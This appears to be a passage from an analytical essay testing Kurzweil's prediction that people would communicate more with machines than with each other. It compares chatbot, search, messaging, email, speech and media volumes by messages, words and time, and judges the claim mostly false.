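People still communicate more with each other than with machines, largely because they talk so much. Kurzweil's second claim is probably already true of email, and it may be true of typed words, since chatbots write much longer replies than people do. It is false of messages and words overall. It is also false of time spent communicating, unless watching a screen counts as communicating with a machine.

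### Chatbots and messaging apps

The most thorough study of chatbot use is a 2025 working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. It analyzed 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. People sent ChatGPT about 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and more than 2.6 billion a year later, according to *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, a news article on the paper. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports more than 700 million weekly users by July 2025, which implies an average of about 3.7 messages a day per weekly user.

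OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer total. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* still lists 2.5 billion a day as the latest official figure, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, ranks countries by messages per person without giving volumes.

A figure for late 2026 therefore has to be an estimate. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November, according to the investment research site Sacra. At 3.7 messages each per day, they would send 4.5 billion a day. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. Applying that increase to everyone gives 6.7 billion, which is generous, because the 2025 paper found that growth was levelling off among long-term users. OpenAI also says people spend four times as long on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined. Adding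 a quarter for those apps brings the total to 8.4 billion, or about 17 billion including replies.

WhatsApp alone carries about six times as many. In 2020, Mark Zuckerberg said it carried roughly 100 billion messages a day, NDTV reported. The Outlier (2024) gave the same figure, along with 7 billion voice notes. The true number is probably higher now. TimelinesAI's *WhatsApp Key Statistics at a Glance (2026)* estimates 100 to 150 billion, but it is a company blog and a weak source.

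The Outlier lists five other messaging services, including WeChat and Telegram, with a combined 4.6 billion monthly users. If those users send messages as often as WhatsApp's 2 billion do, the six services together carry about 330 billion messages a day.

Searches also count as communication with machines, because a machine answers each query. According to Samaa TV's *Is Google in trouble?*, Google handles about 5 trillion queries a year, or nearly 14 billion a day. The table counts each page of results as a reply.

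| Type of exchange | Date | Messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| People and chatbots | late 2026, estimate | 17 billion |
| People and Google Search | 2025 | 28 billion |
| People on WhatsApp | 2020 and 2024 | 100 billion |
| People on six messaging services | 2024, estimate | 330 billion |

Chatbots and Google together come to less than half of WhatsApp's total. Speech far exceeds all of them, at about 10 trillion messages a day if each turn in a conversation is ten words long. The second claim is therefore false when measured by number of messages.

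A judge could reverse this result by counting every file that people's browsers request, which is about 23 trillion a day on the estimates used for the first claim. But that method would count a single click dozens of times.

### Email

By 2014, machines were already sending more consumer email than people were. *How Many Folders Do You Really Need?* (Grbovic, Halawi and colleagues, 2016), first presented that year, examined more than 500 billion messages that Yahoo Mail users received over six months. It found that 90% were machine-generated messages other than spam. The data came only from users who had agreed to take part, and the researchers excluded corporate email, which they considered very different.

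A newer Yahoo sample supports the same conclusion. *Classifying Emails into Human vs Machine Category* (Kang, Shang and Langlois, 2021) reported that 67% of randomly chosen messages came from machines and 5% from people, with 28% unclassified. Machines would still have sent most of the messages even if people had written all the unclassified ones.

People ignore much of this mail, so what they read also matters. Among messages that recipients opened and did not delete, 49% came from machines, 27% came from people and 24% were unclassified. The machine share is still much larger, but if people wrote all the unclassified messages, the human share would be about 51%.

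Yahoo's definition of machine-generated email is also broader than this forecast needs. It includes mass marketing, such as a shop's newsletter that a person may have written and approved for sending. The rule for drafted messages would count that newsletter as coming from a person and an automatic receipt or delivery notice as coming from a machine, but neither Yahoo paper separates the two. A judge using the narrow reading could also object that a receipt nobody answers is hardly an exchange. Even so, the second claim is probably true for consumer email if every message received counts.

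Email could change the result for written messages as a whole. If machines send 90% of it, it would take about 390 billion emails a day to outweigh the six messaging services, or about 100 billion to outweigh WhatsApp alone. The Yahoo users in the 2014 data received just under 3 billion a day. Adding speech would put people far ahead again in either case.

### Words

The best counts of spoken words come from small recorders that people wear during the day. A typical recorder switches on for 30 seconds about five times an hour, without the wearer knowing when. Researchers transcribe the clips and use them to estimate how many words the wearer speaks in a full day.

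Mehl and colleagues used this method with 396 students for their 2007 estimate of 16,000 words a day, and 87% of their data came from Austin, Texas. Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?* (2025), with 2,197 people aged 10 to 94 from 22 samples in four countries. Men averaged 11,950 words a day and women 13,349. Individuals ranged from under 100 to over 120,000.

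People also seem to be talking less. Pfeifer and Mehl (2026), in *Sliding Into Silence?*, found that the average number of words spoken per day fell by 338 a year between 2005 and 2019. News reports give different final figures. Gioino (2026), in *We're 'me-maxxing' so much, we're saying 30% fewer words a day*, describes a 28% drop from 15,959 words to 12,792, but those figures amount to a drop of only 20%. The 12,792 figure appears to be the average for the whole period. The Atlantic's *Another Symptom of Growing Isolation* gives 16,632 words for 2005 and 11,900 for 2019, which matches a 28% drop.

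These researchers have no data from after 2019. Mehl told the University of Arizona's news service that he would be surprised if the trend had reversed, but that he would not extend the findings beyond Western countries (Rajalakshmi, 2026, *Are we talking less?*). The last row of the next table assumes that the decline continued at the same rate and applied everywhere, which favours Kurzweil.

The table shows how many words a day each chatbot user would have to exchange with a machine for all users together to match the speech of 8 billion people. It uses ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users and Weiss and colleagues' estimate of 2.5 billion regular users of generative AI.

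| Spoken words per person a day | World total | Needed per user, 1.2 billion users | Needed per user, 2.5 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,792 (average, 2005 to 2019) | 102 trillion | 85,000 | 41,000 |
| 11,900 (2019) | 95 trillion | 79,000 | 38,000 |
| 9,500 (2026, if the decline continued) | 76 trillion | 63,000 | 30,000 |

Actual use is far lower. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 142,808 conversations that people shared publicly from five chatbots. The average prompt was 135 tokens and the average reply 1,115. At roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, a prompt and its reply total about 940 words. Even on the generous estimate of 5.6 prompts a day, a ChatGPT user exchanges about 5,200 words a day with it, a sixteenth of the 85,000 needed.

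The total for all chatbots is about 7.8 trillion words a day, or 8% to 10% of speech. This is probably too high, since people may be more likely to share long conversations than short ones. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) recruited people to use chatbots for tasks they chose themselves, and found a median prompt of 13 tokens and replies of around 561 tokens. At those lengths, the total would be 3.6 trillion words a day.

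The second claim is therefore false by number of words, but it is much closer to true if only typed words are counted. If the 330 billion messages on the six messaging services average ten words each, they come to 3.3 trillion words a day, slightly less than the lower estimate for chatbots. People may already exchange more typed words with chatbots than with each other on these services. However, chatbots write most of the words in those exchanges, and produced 89% of the tokens in the conversations that Yan and colleagues collected.

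AI companies report much larger numbers of tokens, but most of these are not words exchanged between people and machines. OpenAI says that its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, processes more than 15 billion tokens a minute. That would be about 16 trillion words a day, or a sixth of all speech. But the total includes text that programs send to the model and intermediate steps that no person sees, as well as answers to people.

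Software that works in several steps can also send the same text to the model repeatedly. For example, a system based on Claude processed 545.5 million tokens per run in *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well AI systems understand people from long records of their conversations. The system produced 3 million tokens, some of which were its own reasoning. A system based on OpenAI's Codex did equally well on one measure while processing about 31 times fewer tokens. Token totals therefore depend heavily on how engineers design the software.

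### Time

Bluewin's *Study confirms cliché Women do talk more than men* uses a rule of thumb of ten minutes per 1,000 spoken words. The Association for Psychological Science carries an article that equates 300 words with two to three minutes. At those speeds, someone who says 11,900 words a day talks for between 80 minutes and two hours. In a conversation between two people, each person listens for about as long as they talk, so talking and listening together take roughly two and a half to four hours a day.

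One direct measurement gives a similar figure. In *Smartphone-Detected Ambient Speech and Self-Reported Measures of Anxiety and Depression*, phones recorded 15-second clips around the clock for 86 people, and 16% of the clips contained intelligible speech, which is equivalent to 3.8 hours a day. This probably overstates time spent in conversation, because the phones could pick up strangers and televisions, and a clip counted even if it contained only a few words.

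Chatbots take up far less time in the few studies that measured it:

- In a four-week trial, participants spent an average of 5.32 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and the heaviest user spent 27.65, according to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). The average says little about ordinary habits, since the researchers had asked for at least five minutes a day and most people aimed for the minimum, as *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) explains.
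- For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 American undergraduates donated their complete chat histories from December 2022 to January 2024. They averaged 45 sessions of 13.2 minutes, or about ten hours in total over as much as 13 months.

Both studies are old for such a fast-growing technology. But even if all 2.5 billion regular users of generative AI now spent half an hour a day with it, more than the heaviest user in the trial, the average over the world's population would be under ten minutes a day. Those users would each need to spend eight hours a day with it to match two and a half hours of conversation for everyone on Earth.

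If watching counts as communication, the result reverses, because even Bohn and Short's figure for media use in 1960 is well above the time people now spend in conversation.

| What counts as communicating with a machine | Minutes per person a day | Second claim by time |
|---|---|---|
| Using chatbots | under 10 | false |
| Using chatbots and searching, at a minute per Google search | about 11 | false |
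| All use of media | 444 (United States, 1960) | true, probably since at least 1960 |

But films and articles are better treated as communication with the people who made them. The second claim is then also false when communication is measured in bytes, because most Internet traffic is video, and people made most of it. Browsing a social media feed is a less obvious case, because a program chooses the posts, but people wrote them, or at least the reader assumes they did.

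### Bots and AI text that people take for human

People often use AI to write to each other. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) asked 647 people about the previous two weeks. Close to half had sent someone a message that a chatbot had written or edited, and over 10% had done so at least every other day. These figures count people rather than messages, so they do not show what share of anyone's messages AI writes. They also have little bearing on the second claim, since a chatbot's draft counts as a human message if a person approves it.

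Someone who spends an evening chatting with a fake dating profile run by a bot has communicated with a machine, whether or not they realise it. In the totals for messaging services, such exchanges count as human, as do automated notices from businesses.

Outsiders cannot easily measure what share of these messages comes from bots and automated senders, because WhatsApp encrypts its traffic and platforms can count only the bots they detect. For the claim to hold, with 17 billion chatbot messages already on the machine side, that share would need to be about 47% across the six services, or 42% on WhatsApp alone. That seems unlikely for private messages, which people send mostly to family, friends and colleagues.

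Bots could more plausibly reach a majority on public social media, where people often read posts by strangers. Their share would also depend on whether a judge counted posts or readings of them. If the judge counted readings, one bot post read by a million people could count as a million exchanges between a person and a machine, while a thousand bot posts that nobody opened would add nothing because they involve no person.
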